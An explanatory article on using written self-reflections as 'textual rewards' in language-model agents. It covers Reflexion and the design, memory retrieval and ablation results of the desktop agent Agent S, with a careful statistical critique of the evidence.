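# Written self-reflections as rewards in hierarchical language-model agents

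## Agents, subtasks and feedback in words

Written self-reflections are short texts in which a language model describes what it did in an attempt at a task, what worked and what to change. Some language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks step by step, keep these texts and add them to the model's prompt before later attempts. The texts then play the role of a numerical reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. *Agent S* (Agashe, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent of this sort that operates a desktop computer, and refers to the agent's written summaries as "textual rewards".

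An agent that reflects usually also gets extra attempts, a longer prompt and some outside check on whether it succeeded. Any of these could raise its score even if the reflection contained nothing useful, so a higher score alone does not show that the words themselves improve later attempts.

### The agent loop and the division of labour

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model receives an observation, such as a screenshot, and writes an action, such as a mouse click. The environment changes and a new observation comes back. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write the choice of action at step $t$ as

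$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation, $I$ is a fixed instruction and $m_t$ is any text the agent has retrieved from memory. The policy $\pi_\theta$ gives each possible action a probability, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and a trajectory, $\tau = \langle (o_1,a_1),\dots,(o_T,a_T)\rangle$, is the full record of its observations and actions.

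Past experience can enter the formula through $\theta$ or $m_t$. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes $\theta$, while an agent that stores reflections changes $m_t$ and leaves the model as it was.

A user might ask an agent to find three hotel receipts in a mailbox, enter the totals in a spreadsheet and send the sheet to an accountant. This may take thirty or forty clicks and keystrokes, and their order matters because the agent cannot add up receipts it has not opened. Agashe and colleagues argue for explicit planning partly because desktop tasks consist of such interdependent actions, so the agent needs intermediate goals and a way to track its progress. A hierarchical agent splits the work between a manager, which plans, and a worker, which acts. The manager writes a list of subtasks (save the attachments, fill in the sheet, send it), and the worker carries them out one at a time.

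The split keeps the worker's prompt short, and it lets the manager write a new plan from the current state of the screen when a subtask fails. It also makes written feedback easier to reuse. Few users will repeat the whole receipts task, but many otherwise different tasks involve saving an attachment, so a note about that subtask has more chances to be useful. However, the split introduces a new kind of error, in which the worker correctly follows a wrong instruction from the manager.

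### Reward as a number

In reinforcement learning a reward is a number that comes back after an action or at the end of an episode. The training algorithm uses it to make the actions that led to high rewards more probable. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the update after an episode with total reward $R$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

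where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Each term in the sum is the change in the parameters that would make action $a_t$ more likely. All the terms share the same multiplier $R$. If the agent sends the accountant the right spreadsheet after opening two irrelevant menus on the way, the update therefore makes opening those menus more likely as well. Over many episodes such accidents tend to average out, because useless actions turn up in failures about as often as in successes, but the averaging takes a great many episodes.

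Hierarchical reinforcement learning typically rewards the manager for the whole task and the worker for reaching the subgoal that the manager set. Suppose the worker saves all three receipts correctly and the message later goes to the wrong address. The worker still gets its reward for saving them, and the failure no longer counts against those steps. This requires a way to check whether each subgoal was reached, but most environments check only the final result. Agashe and colleagues compare their summaries to this scheme, with retrieval from memory replacing parameter updates.

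The credit assignment problem is the difficulty of working out which step deserves the credit or the blame for an outcome. Identifying one faulty step among thirty takes about five bits of information ($\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$), and among 250 steps about eight, but a verdict of success or failure supplies at most one bit. The trajectory contains far more information, such as an error message or a screen that did not change after a click, which a single number at the end leaves out. The main argument for feedback in words is that a language model that reads the whole trajectory can in principle point to the step where things went wrong, though it can also point to the wrong step.

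### What five benchmarks report back

Research on written reflections draws repeatedly on five benchmarks, and they differ in how much an agent can find out from its score.

OSWorld is the closest to everyday computer use. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop with programs such as Chrome, Thunderbird and LibreOffice. When the agent stops or runs out of steps (15 in their experiments), a script specific to the task inspects the resulting files and settings. It returns 1 for success, sometimes a fraction for partial success, and otherwise 0. The agent receives no reward for earlier steps. Humans completed 72.36% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12.24%.

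Those scores are now out of date. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site lists a July 2025 version, OSWorld-Verified, in which faulty tasks were repaired. On this version, the model Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0% and the best agent system 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which introduced a successor benchmark in June 2026, reports an average of more than 250 agent steps per task, against fewer than 30 in the original. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, says the new benchmark has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and have about 27 weighted checkpoints each. Such checkpoints are one way to make a numerical score more informative.

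*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a set of household tasks in text form. The agent explores rooms with short commands, such as going to a drawer, opening it or heating an object. The six types of task include placing an object somewhere, cleaning or cooling an object before placing it, and examining an object under a lamp. The usual test set has 134 tasks in rooms that did not appear in training. The environment signals only whether the task is complete.

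In *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the agent shops in a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products. Its purchase earns a score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of requested features that the product has. The score is reduced if the product is the wrong kind. One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are waterproof, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. A waterproof pair in the right colour and price range but with hard soles would meet three of the four conditions and earn 0.75. The agent sees the score but not which condition it missed. Success means a score of 1, which human experts reached 59.6% of the time. Papers may report the average score or the success rate, and the two are easy to confuse.

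The HotpotQA dataset (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions whose answers depend on more than one Wikipedia article. One question asks for the former band of a member of Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the album "Apple" was released. The agent has to identify the singer, Andrew Wood, in one article and find his earlier band, Malfunkshun, in another. Grading usually means comparing the agent's answer with the one in the dataset.

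ARC-AGI tests abstract reasoning with coloured grids, in a format François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each problem typically shows two to five pairs of grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). The grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. The second version needs longer chains of reasoning, and the third replaces the static grids with small interactive games that come without instructions (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Current models score close to the maximum on all three versions. The September 2026 announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 98.5%, 95.0% and 99.9%. Grid problems remain useful for studying memory because researchers can generate families of them with known rules. Zhang, Lin and colleagues built such a set, ARC-AGI Stream, for *Useful Memories Become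 Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026). Every problem in it has a known correct solution, so if an agent learns a bad lesson from correct solutions, the fault lies in how it wrote the lesson.

### Reflexion

The written alternative to a numerical reward goes back to Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*. Their system has three parts, all of which can be prompts to the same language model. The actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory $\tau_t$. The evaluator turns the trajectory into a score, $r_t = M_e(\tau_t)$, which is often just pass or fail. If the attempt failed, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the earlier reflections, and writes a short text about what went wrong and what to try next. The system adds this text to a memory that holds only the latest one to three entries, resets the environment, and runs the actor again on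 the same task with the memory in its prompt. The loop continues until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out. (Later systems often give both jobs, judging and summarising, to a single evaluator.)

Shinn and colleagues give an example from ALFWorld in which the task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first trial, the agent searches the drawers, finds both a mug and a lamp on desk 1, takes the mug, walks to desk 2 and tries twice to switch on the lamp from there. Neither attempt works, and the trial fails. In its reflection, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and notes that the lamp is on desk 1. In the second trial, it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug and switches on the lamp.

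The mug came first again in the successful trial, so the advice about order cannot have been what helped. The information about where the lamp stood seems to have helped, though this is only one example. A reflection can be useful even when its diagnosis is doubtful, and it is hard to tell from the text alone which part helped.

On ALFWorld, with a GPT-3 model as actor, the system solved 130 of the 134 tasks within 12 trials. This was 22 percentage points more than the same agent without reflections, which also got fresh trials but stopped improving after the sixth or seventh. On 100 HotpotQA questions, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% for a GPT-4 agent that searched Wikipedia, and from 68% to 80% for one given the relevant paragraphs in advance. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, accuracy rose from 80% for GPT-4 alone to 91%. But on MBPP, another Python test, it fell from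 80.1% to 77.1%, largely because too many faulty programs passed the system's own tests. With a much weaker model, StarChat-beta, HumanEval accuracy was 26% with or without reflections.

The source of the success or failure signal matters, and it differed between tasks. On ALFWorld, the environment reported when a task was complete, and a hand-written rule ended any attempt in which the model repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. On HotpotQA, a grader compared each answer with the correct one between trials. The model was told whether its answer was right but never shown the correct answer, and it retried only the questions it had got wrong. This loop requires an answer key, which a user asking a real question would not have. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and a computer ran them, so the signal depended partly on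 the model's judgement and partly on real execution.

Shinn and colleagues also tried reflection without the tests, on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. Accuracy fell to 52%, from 60% with a single attempt. Without tests to show whether its program already worked, the system kept editing it, and some edits made it worse. The early success of Reflexion is therefore evidence for written feedback combined with a fairly reliable check, and doesn't show that a model can improve through reflection alone. Shinn and colleagues list the dependence on self-evaluation and the lack of a formal guarantee of success as weaknesses.

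The method did not help on WebShop. Shinn and colleagues ran it on 100 shopping requests and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its reflections contained little of use. They attribute this to the amount of exploration the task requires. In ALFWorld, the observations list the objects and places the agent can act on, and a Wikipedia search can work with a loosely worded query. A shop's search engine needs more precise wording, and an agent that has tried only similar queries has little to reflect on. The experiment used models from 2023, so it does not show how current models would perform. But the explanation does not depend on the model's age, because a reflection can draw only on what the trajectory contains.

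### Finding the right reflection

Reflexion uses a note only for further attempts at the same task and keeps at most three, so all of them fit into the prompt. An agent that carries notes from one task to the next soon has hundreds and must select a few. Shinn and colleagues suggested extending Reflexion with a vector database, which Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* as the simplest and most widely used form of agent memory.

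Embedding retrieval works as follows. A separate model, the embedding model, turns a text into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The agent stores each note under a key, for instance a description of the subtask it belongs to, together with the key's vector $k$. When a new subtask comes up, the agent computes the vector $q$ of its description and compares it with every stored key, typically by cosine similarity:

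$$\cos(q,k) = \frac{q \cdot k}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert k \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The agent then fetches the note with the highest value, or the top few notes. A request to save the attachment from a hotel's message would probably match a note about downloading a file from an email, even though the two descriptions share few words.

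The calculation measures how similar two descriptions are, not whether the note will help. Unless the designer sets a minimum similarity, the search always returns something, however poor the match. It also can't detect that a note is wrong. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge can remain close in meaning to a query. For example, a note giving the location of a mail program's download button will match just as well after an update moves the button.

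## How Agent S turns a finished subtask into a stored summary

Unlike Reflexion, Agent S, which Simular released in October 2024, keeps its notes for use in other tasks. It therefore needs rules for what to store and when to retrieve it. It has a manager, a worker, a reflector that comments while the worker acts, and an evaluator that writes the summaries. All four are prompts to a language model such as GPT-4o.

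Agashe and colleagues illustrate Agent S with a user who has a sheet of sales figures and asks for the total, the monthly average and a chart. This section follows the first subtask, calculating the total, from the request to the stored summary.

### What the agent sees and does

Before each action, Agent S receives a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which lists the buttons, menus and text fields on the screen. The system numbers every item in the list. It also runs text recognition on the screenshot and adds any words the list lacks. The model can then write `agent.click(41, 1, "left")` to click once on item 41, and a program works out where that item is on the screen.

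The model has eleven actions. Nine operate the computer or handle text, such as clicking, typing, scrolling, dragging and switching between programs. The other two, *done* and *fail*, mark the work as a success or a failure. The model may take only one action per step, so it gets the result of each action before choosing the next.

### From the request to a queue of subtasks

The manager starts with the user's request, $T_u$, and the first observation of the screen, $O_0$. From these it writes a query $Q$ in the form "How to do X":

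$$Q = \mathrm{LLM}(T_u, O_0)$$

For the sales sheet, $Q$ might be "How to calculate total and average sales and create a chart in LibreOffice Calc". The user never mentioned LibreOffice Calc, but the manager can see on the screen that the program is open. The system then uses the same query for a web search and for a search of narrative memory, $M_n$, the store of summaries of whole tasks:

$$K_{\text{web}} = \mathrm{Retrieve}(\text{Web}, Q), \qquad E_{n_u} = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M_n, Q)$$

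In the illustration, the web search returns instructions for inserting a chart, and the memory returns a note that the SUM formula worked in a similar calculation. The web can cover programs that the agent has never used, while the memory covers what happened when this agent tried something similar. Another call to the model merges the two into a single guideline:

$$K_{\text{fused}} = \mathrm{LLM}(E_{n_u}, K_{\text{web}})$$

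With this guideline, the manager writes a queue of subtasks $\langle s_0, \dots, s_n \rangle$, with each subtask after the ones it depends on. It also writes a context note $C_{s_i}$ for each subtask, with information the worker will need. For the sales total, the manager might note that the figures are in cells A2 to A20 and the total belongs in A21.

### The worker's loop

Before its first action, the worker searches episodic memory, $M_e$, the store of summaries of finished subtasks:

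$$E_{s_i} = \mathrm{Retrieve}(M_e, \langle T_u, s_i, C_{s_i} \rangle)$$

The angle brackets mean that the system joins the task, the subtask and the context note into one text. The search uses embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Including the task helps separate subtasks with similar names, since exporting a file from an image editor takes different clicks from exporting one from a spreadsheet. But it also lets words irrelevant to the subtask influence the match.

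The worker then acts in a loop. At each step it writes a response in four parts, which check whether the last action worked, describe the screen, state the next step in ordinary words, and give the same step as a command. In the illustration, the worker types `=SUM(Sheet1.A2:A20)`. The choice of action depends on the retrieved summary, the current observation $o_j$ and a comment from the reflector, $\mathrm{TR}_i$, which reads the trajectory so far:

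$$a_j = \mathrm{LLM}\big(E_{s_i},\, o_j,\, \mathrm{TR}_i(\tau)\big)$$

Agashe and colleagues call this component the trajectory reflector. It is meant to suggest alternatives and stop the worker from repeating itself while the worker can still change course. A stored summary describes a finished attempt, so it can only help later ones.

The reflector does not always get the worker unstuck. In one failed spreadsheet task, the worker had to fill a column with sequence numbers by dragging the small handle at the corner of cell B2 down to B23. It picked the wrong items on the screen and kept dragging for five steps without correcting the mistake.

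When the worker judges the subtask complete, it signals DONE, and the next subtask in the queue can begin. If it signals FAIL instead, the manager replans. The new plan has to start from whatever state the failed attempt left the desktop in, whereas Reflexion resets the environment between trials.

### Writing the summary

A DONE signal also calls the evaluator, $S$. It reads the trajectory of the subtask, $\tau_i$, and summarises the strategy that the worker used. The system saves this summary, $r_{s_i}$, in episodic memory:

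$$r_{s_i} = S(\tau_i), \qquad M_e \leftarrow \mathrm{Save}(M_e, \langle Q, s_i, C_{s_i} \rangle, r_{s_i})$$

For the sales total, the stored entry might look like this:

- **Key:** How to calculate total and average sales and create a chart in LibreOffice Calc. Calculate the total sales. The figures are in A2 to A20, and the total belongs in A21.
- **Summary:** Click the empty cell below the figures with `agent.click()`. Enter a SUM formula that covers the whole range with `agent.type()`, and press Enter. Check that the cell shows a number.

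(The wording is invented, but the mixture of plain instructions and named actions follows the illustration by Agashe and colleagues.)

Agashe and colleagues define the first part of the key inconsistently. In the main text it is the manager's query $Q$, as above, but in the appendix formulas it is the user's request $T_u$. Either would work if the system used the same one for saving and searching. If it saved under $Q$ and searched with $T_u$, it would compare a rephrased question with the original request, and even an identical subtask would not match perfectly.

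The evaluator has to decide what to leave out, because successful trajectories contain mistakes too. In one task, the worker had to replace a word throughout a document. It typed the new word into the wrong field, then corrected itself. In another, it restored a deleted poster from the Trash, did not detect that it had succeeded, and tried again. A useful summary of either attempt would omit the mistake. The evaluator has no reference solution, so it has to infer from the trajectory which steps were necessary.

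The evaluator writes a second kind of summary when the whole task ends, either because the worker has completed every subtask or because the agent has run out of steps. This one goes into narrative memory under the key $Q$:

$$M_n \leftarrow \mathrm{Save}(M_n, Q, E_{n_u})$$

The appendix calls this text a "task completion reward", but its symbol in the formula is $E_{n_u}$, which elsewhere stands for the experience that the manager retrieves. Both names refer to the same text, which the system saves as a reward and later retrieves as experience.

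### Two stores for two readers

The two memories differ in more than the length of the attempts they cover.

| | Episodic memory | Narrative memory |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | The worker | The manager |
| What an entry covers | One subtask | A whole task |
| Key | Task query, subtask and context note | Task query |
| Content | A complete plan with specific actions | A description of the approach, without specific actions |
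| Which attempts | Only subtasks the worker marked DONE | Successful and failed tasks |

The worker needs a list of past clicks, but the manager does not click on anything, so the list would only lengthen its prompt. Even for the worker, an exact copy of an old action may be of little use, because the item numbers refer to one particular list of what was on the screen. Item 41 may be a menu in one list and a button in another. This may be why the sample episodic entry in Agashe and colleagues' illustration names the actions but leaves their brackets empty.

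Keeping failures in narrative memory makes sense because a bad plan can serve as a warning. A user once asked Agent S to remove the tracking data Amazon had saved in the browser. The manager's plan included an irrelevant subtask, updating the browser, and put it too early in the queue. The task failed. A summary that mentioned the unnecessary update could help the manager avoid it on similar tasks.

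If a worker drags the wrong item five times and then signals FAIL, episodic memory doesn't change, so later workers get no warning from it. The summary of the whole task may mention the problem, but it leaves out the specific actions, and only the manager reads it. A later worker can learn of the problem only if the manager happens to include it in a context note. Reflexion, by contrast, writes a reflection only after a failure. Both systems store text about past attempts, but an Agent S worker mostly reads about steps that seemed to work rather than diagnoses of errors.

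The DONE rule keeps many bad recipes out of episodic memory, but it depends on the worker's own judgement. The evaluator, too, decides whether a whole task succeeded without human feedback or access to the correct result. (A later section covers how often such judgements are wrong.)

### Filling the memory through practice

A new agent has nothing to retrieve, so Agashe and colleagues let Agent S practise on tasks that a language model generates, in a phase they call self-supervised exploration. The model lists the 50 most common tasks for the programs that appear in OSWorld and in WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. It is also given the starting screens of benchmark tasks and generates a different task for each screen.

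Agent S attempts these tasks using only web searches, since its memories are still empty. No person supplies solutions or labels the attempts. The evaluator summarises the attempts as usual, so each practice task can add one entry to narrative memory and several to episodic memory. For example, if the agent practises making a bar chart from a list of expenses, the manager gets a note on how to approach charts, and the worker gets separate notes on selecting the data and inserting the chart.

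The second kind of practice task gives the agent an advantage on the benchmark. The agent does not see the test tasks or their solutions, but it has already worked in the same files and windows, and its notes may describe them. It will not have practiced on an ordinary user's documents, so the benchmark results show how well the memory works when the practice closely resembles the test.

The agent keeps adding summaries after the practice phase, including while it works through the benchmark. A summary from the tenth task can help with the fiftieth, so the score may depend partly on task order.

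Users do not have to run the practice phase themselves. According to the documentation for Simular's *Agent S2*, the second version, the program downloads a ready-made knowledge base for Linux, macOS or Windows when it first starts and adds to it during use. A new user's agent begins with notes from other computers, which may have had different program versions and settings.

### The rules in the code

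Agashe and colleagues describe retrieval in general terms, but the effect of a memory depends on details such as how many entries the system fetches. Commonplace, a separate project that keeps notes for later reuse, reviewed the published code and documented several of these details for the first two versions of Agent S.

Each search fetches only the entry whose key has the highest cosine similarity to the query, so the worker cannot compare two notes and notice that they disagree. The search skips an entry whose key is identical to the query. Commonplace gives no reason for this, but it means an agent that repeats a benchmark task can't simply look up its own earlier attempt. Skipping these entries also makes the memory almost the opposite of Reflexion's, which holds notes only on the task at hand.

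The manager retrieves a summary only when it first plans, and the worker retrieves one only when it begins a subtask. The system adds the summary to the instructions and tells the model that it may refer to it if useful. If an unexpected dialog box appears later, the worker does not search again, even if the memory contains a note about it.

The system saves a summary only if its key is not already in the store. The first summary under a key therefore stays there permanently, even if a later attempt finds a faster method or the old one stops working. This will rarely matter in episodic memory, because the manager writes the subtask and context note anew each time and seldom uses exactly the same words. The store will usually end up with several entries under slightly different keys, some of them out of date. The code does not merge these entries, remove old ones or check for contradictions.

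Commonplace found that the system writes a summary when a task or subtask ends, and saves it without requiring a verifier's approval or a score from the environment. The evaluator mostly reads the worker's written plans and the reflector's comments. If the worker misread the screen and wrote that a file had been saved, the evaluator may repeat the claim in the summary. The reflector's advice can also end up there, although the system does not store it separately.

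In *UI-Evol*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues try to correct stored knowledge after an agent has used it. They extract the sequence of actions the agent actually took and use it to revise the instructions the agent had retrieved. Their motivation was that, in their analysis, agents completed only 41% of tasks even when 90% of the knowledge was correct. So correct knowledge in the prompt doesn't guarantee correct actions, and a system can retrieve the right knowledge without improving the result.

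Simular has since moved away from stored summaries. The August 2025 release notes for version 2.5, by Agashe and colleagues, describe it as simpler and faster. In the setup instructions, reflection during the task is on by default, and there is no mention of a knowledge base. Commonplace reports that the third version has no lasting store of experience, and that the agent reflects as it works and discards the reflections when the task ends. The designers evidently no longer considered the store essential, but this does not show that the summaries were useless, because the underlying models and much of the design changed at the same time.

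### A good match and a misleading one

Suppose episodic memory holds three entries. The first is the one about the sales total, and its summary recommends a SUM formula. The second is about a sheet with a filter that hides some rows, and its summary recommends the SUBTOTAL function, which leaves out those rows. The third is about line spacing in a word processor.

Two new subtasks come up:

- **Query A:** How to summarise yearly expenses in LibreOffice Calc. Calculate the total expenses. The figures are in C2 to C40, and the total belongs in C41.
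- **Query B:** How to find the northern region's sales in LibreOffice Calc. Calculate the total sales. The figures are in B2 to B200, and the total belongs in E1.

The table shows illustrative similarities, which do not come from a real embedding model.

| Stored subtask | Advice in the summary | Similarity to A | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate the total sales | Use SUM on the whole range | **0.86** | **0.91** |
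| Add up the rows that remain after filtering | Use SUBTOTAL, which skips filtered rows | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Set double line spacing | Select the text and open the spacing menu | 0.24 | 0.22 |

For query A, the search returns the first entry, which gives the right advice. The worker has to replace the old range with C2 to C40, which the context note supplies. The mismatch between "sales" and "expenses" does no harm because the method is the same.

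For query B, the search returns the same entry with an even higher similarity, but this time the advice is wrong. The manager had planned two subtasks, filtering the table to show only the northern region and then calculating the total. The filter is already on when the worker reaches the second subtask, but SUM also adds hidden rows, so the formula gives the sales of all regions. The second entry had the right method, but the system fetches only the closest match.

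The search could not detect the problem because its query contains only the task, the subtask and the context note, not the worker's current screen. The manager wrote the context note before anyone had applied the filter. The worker sees the screen, so a capable model might notice the filter and ignore the advice, but a less careful one would see a plausible number appear in E1 and signal DONE.

The mistake could then spread. After the DONE signal, the evaluator would write a summary that again recommends SUM, and the system would save it under a key that mentions the northern region's sales. When the user asks for the southern region next month, this entry will probably be the closest match.

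*Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) has the manager revise the remaining subtasks after each one is complete, using the latest screen. The original Agent S did this only after a failure. In the example, the new manager would have the filtered table as input before it wrote the second subtask, so it could mention the filter there. That would bring the query closer to the SUBTOTAL entry. This would still depend on the manager identifying the filter as relevant, since Agent S2 draws on the same kind of knowledge base as its predecessor.

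A higher similarity threshold would not have helped, because the misleading match scored higher than the good one. Fetching two or three entries would have given the worker the SUBTOTAL note, but also a longer prompt with more irrelevant text. Zhang, Bu and colleagues criticise agent memories more generally for treating experiences as isolated fragments and relying on "brittle semantic retrieval". Their own system, CA3Mem, links experiences in a graph instead.

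### Is a summary a reward?

Agashe and colleagues use the word "reward" deliberately. In their formal description, the desktop environment has an ordinary reward function that gives each action in each state a number between 0 and 1. A different signal reaches the memories, and a diagram on their poster labels it as text.

The Agent S paper's comparison with hierarchical reinforcement learning has some basis. Like a reward, a summary arrives after an episode and depends on what happened in it. The manager and the worker each get their own summaries, which can change what the agent does later without anyone programming the change.

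The way they change it is very different, however. A change to the parameters $\theta$ affects every later action, whereas a summary only becomes one more entry in a list. For a new query $q$, the system picks the entry

$$j^* = \arg\max_j \cos(q, k_j)$$

where $k_j$ is the vector of the $j$-th stored key. Suppose the evaluator now adds a summary with key $k_{\text{new}}$. It reaches the worker's prompt only if

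$$\cos(q, k_{\text{new}}) > \max_j \cos(q, k_j)$$

with the maximum taken over the older entries. If the new key comes second by the smallest margin, the worker's prompt is exactly what it would have been without the new summary. An excellent lesson can therefore sit in the memory for months without any effect.

Numeric rewards can also be compared, so a learning algorithm can come to prefer a method that earns 0.9 on average over one that earns 0.4. Summaries have no such ranking. A method that took three clicks and one that took thirty rank equally in episodic memory, as long as the worker declared both subtasks done. In the filter example, the SUM entry would stay in place even if the user complained.

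Because there is no number, the system also cannot average out useless actions over many attempts. An Agent S worker reads one summary of one episode. The evaluator may identify a useless click and omit it, removing in one step what averaging would remove slowly. If it does not, nothing later in the process will correct the mistake.

The DONE signal is the part of episodic memory that most resembles a numerical reward. If the reward $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a policy-gradient update makes the actions in a successful episode more probable and leaves the parameters unchanged after a failure. The DONE rule similarly keeps successful subtasks for the worker to imitate and discards failed ones. The worker issues this one-bit signal before the evaluator writes anything. The evaluator's summary works more like a demonstration of how an earlier worker did the subtask.

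Narrative memory fits the comparison with rewards less well because it keeps failures. A failed task earns no reward in the usual sense, but its summary may be more useful to the manager than that of another success. The summary serves as advice, and the manager has to work out from the wording whether to copy the approach or avoid it. Its effect therefore depends on how a model reads it, rather than following from an update rule as a numerical reward's does.

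"Textual reward" is therefore a reasonable name for the summaries' role in the system, but a poor description of how they work. They are more like entries in a notebook, from which the agent reads a single entry chosen by its title. Whether the summaries improve the agent's performance depends on their quality and on the accuracy of the search.

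## Tests that remove memory, summaries and hierarchy from Agent S

In October 2024, Agent S completed 20.58% of OSWorld's 369 tasks with GPT-4o, counting partial credit, while OSWorld's own baseline agent completed 11.21% with the same model. Agashe and colleagues presented Agent S's score as the best at the time. The gain was largest in professional software such as VS Code and GIMP, where success rose from 14.29% to 36.73%. It was small in tasks that span several programs (7.46% to 10.53%), although planning and reusable subtasks ought to matter most there.

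The two agents differ in far more than memory. The baseline had to give screen coordinates for each click, while Agent S could choose an item by its number. Agent S also searched the web, split the task into subtasks and commented on its own work as it went. To find out which of these parts mattered, Agashe and colleagues ran ablations, tests that remove one component and measure the change in performance.

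### One part at a time

Every version used GPT-4o. The tests covered a sample of 65 tasks from the benchmark's five categories because running every version on the whole benchmark would have cost too much. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of tasks, with fractions where tasks received partial credit.

| Version | Success rate | Tasks out of 65 | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
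| Full Agent S | 26.15% | 17 | |
| No memory updates after practice | 23.08% | 15 | 0.5 |
| No narrative memory | 21.41% | 13.9 | 0.25 |
| No manager | 20.00% | 13 | 0.125 |
| No episodic memory | 18.46% | 12 | 0.0625 |
| Full trajectories instead of summaries | 18.46% | 12 | 0.0625 |
| No web knowledge | 16.80% | 10.9 | 0.031 |
| No practice phase | 15.38% | 10 | 0.016 |
| No web knowledge and neither memory | 13.85% | 9 | 0.008 |
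| OSWorld's baseline agent | 10.77% | 7 | 0.002 |

(The last column compares each version with the full system, on assumptions explained below. It treats a nearly complete task as a success.)

Every removal lowered Agent S's score. Without episodic memory, which the worker reads, it solved five fewer tasks: two in everyday programs and one each in system settings, office software and professional software. With or without this memory, it solved two of the 16 tasks that span several programs.

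The effects of removing each part separately do not add up to the effect of removing them all. Agent S solved about six fewer tasks without web knowledge, five fewer without episodic memory and three fewer without narrative memory, a total of 14, but only eight fewer without all three. It solved nine tasks with neither web knowledge nor memory, and about 11 with both memories but no web knowledge. On these figures, the memories contributed around two tasks on their own and more in combination with web searches. Agashe and colleagues also describe the memories as working together with the web search, but differences this small could be due to chance.

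Adding a manager also helped more when Agent S had web knowledge and memory. It raised the number of completed tasks from 13 to 17 with them, and from 8 to 9 without them. This fits the design, since a manager with better information can write better plans.

Agashe and colleagues also gave the retrieved knowledge to OSWorld's baseline agent, but its total rose only from seven completed tasks to eight. It gained two everyday tasks and two professional ones, but lost both of its successes in system settings and its only one in office software. The same kind of knowledge added five tasks to the total of a version of Agent S without a manager. The baseline may have benefited less because it could not reliably click on the right thing.

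Agashe and colleagues never removed both memories while keeping web search, so the table does not show how much the stored summaries contribute as a whole.

### Is a difference of five tasks enough?

Both versions attempted the same 65 tasks, so the appropriate test is a paired one. It ignores the tasks that both solved or both failed and looks only at those where the results differed. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the full system solved, and $c$ the number that only the version without episodic memory solved. If the memory made no difference, each of these $b+c$ tasks would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For $b>c$ it is

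$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

The published totals, 17 and 12, give $b-c=5$ but not the two numbers separately. The most favourable case for memory is $b=5$ and $c=0$, in which the full system solved everything the other version did and five tasks more. Then

$$p = 2\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{5} = 0.0625$$

This narrowly misses the conventional threshold of 0.05, and any other split is weaker. With six tasks against one, $p$ is 0.125, and with ten against five it is 0.30. A one-sided test would halve the best case to 0.031, but it would assume in advance that memory cannot hurt performance, which is wrong because a summary can clearly mislead the agent.

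The most favourable case is also not very likely, because a language model may take different actions when it repeats a task. The published results do not include repeated runs of the ablations. A later agent gives some idea of the variation: Yutori's copy of the official OSWorld-Verified leaderboard lists a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points over ten runs of Agent S3. If results on a sample of 65 tasks varied in proportion, two runs of the same agent would typically differ by about three tasks. (This is only a rough guide, since Agent S3 is a different agent with a stronger model.)

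All the removals lowered the score, but this does not make up for the small sample, because the comparisons are not independent. Each uses the same result for the full system. If that run was lucky and a typical one would have solved 15 tasks, the apparent value of every component is two tasks too high.

The evidence is stronger when several components are removed together. Without web knowledge and both memories, Agent S solved eight fewer tasks. This difference has a p-value below 0.05 as long as the reduced version solved no more than two tasks that the full version failed. This is reasonable evidence that some combination of web knowledge and stored experience helped GPT-4o on these tasks, but not that episodic memory helped by itself.

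A larger test could have shown whether the difference was likely to be due to chance. Suppose the two versions had different results on 15 of the 65 tasks, with one doing better on ten and the other on five. The same proportions on all 369 tasks would give about 57 against 28, with a p-value of roughly 0.002.

Even that would not show why the summaries helped. An ablation removes the evaluator's advice along with a block of text that names the right program and lists some valid actions. A better control would still give the worker a summary but change its content, for instance by using one from an unrelated subtask. Commonplace reviewed the published code and found no such test, nor any check on whether a retrieved summary changed a particular action.

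### Summaries, raw records and practice

Another ablation tests the wording more directly. Agashe and colleagues stored full trajectories instead of the evaluator's summaries, so the agent still had its past experience, but in raw form. It solved 12 tasks, compared with 17 when it had the summaries. It also solved 12 without any episodic memory, and the same statistical doubt applies here.

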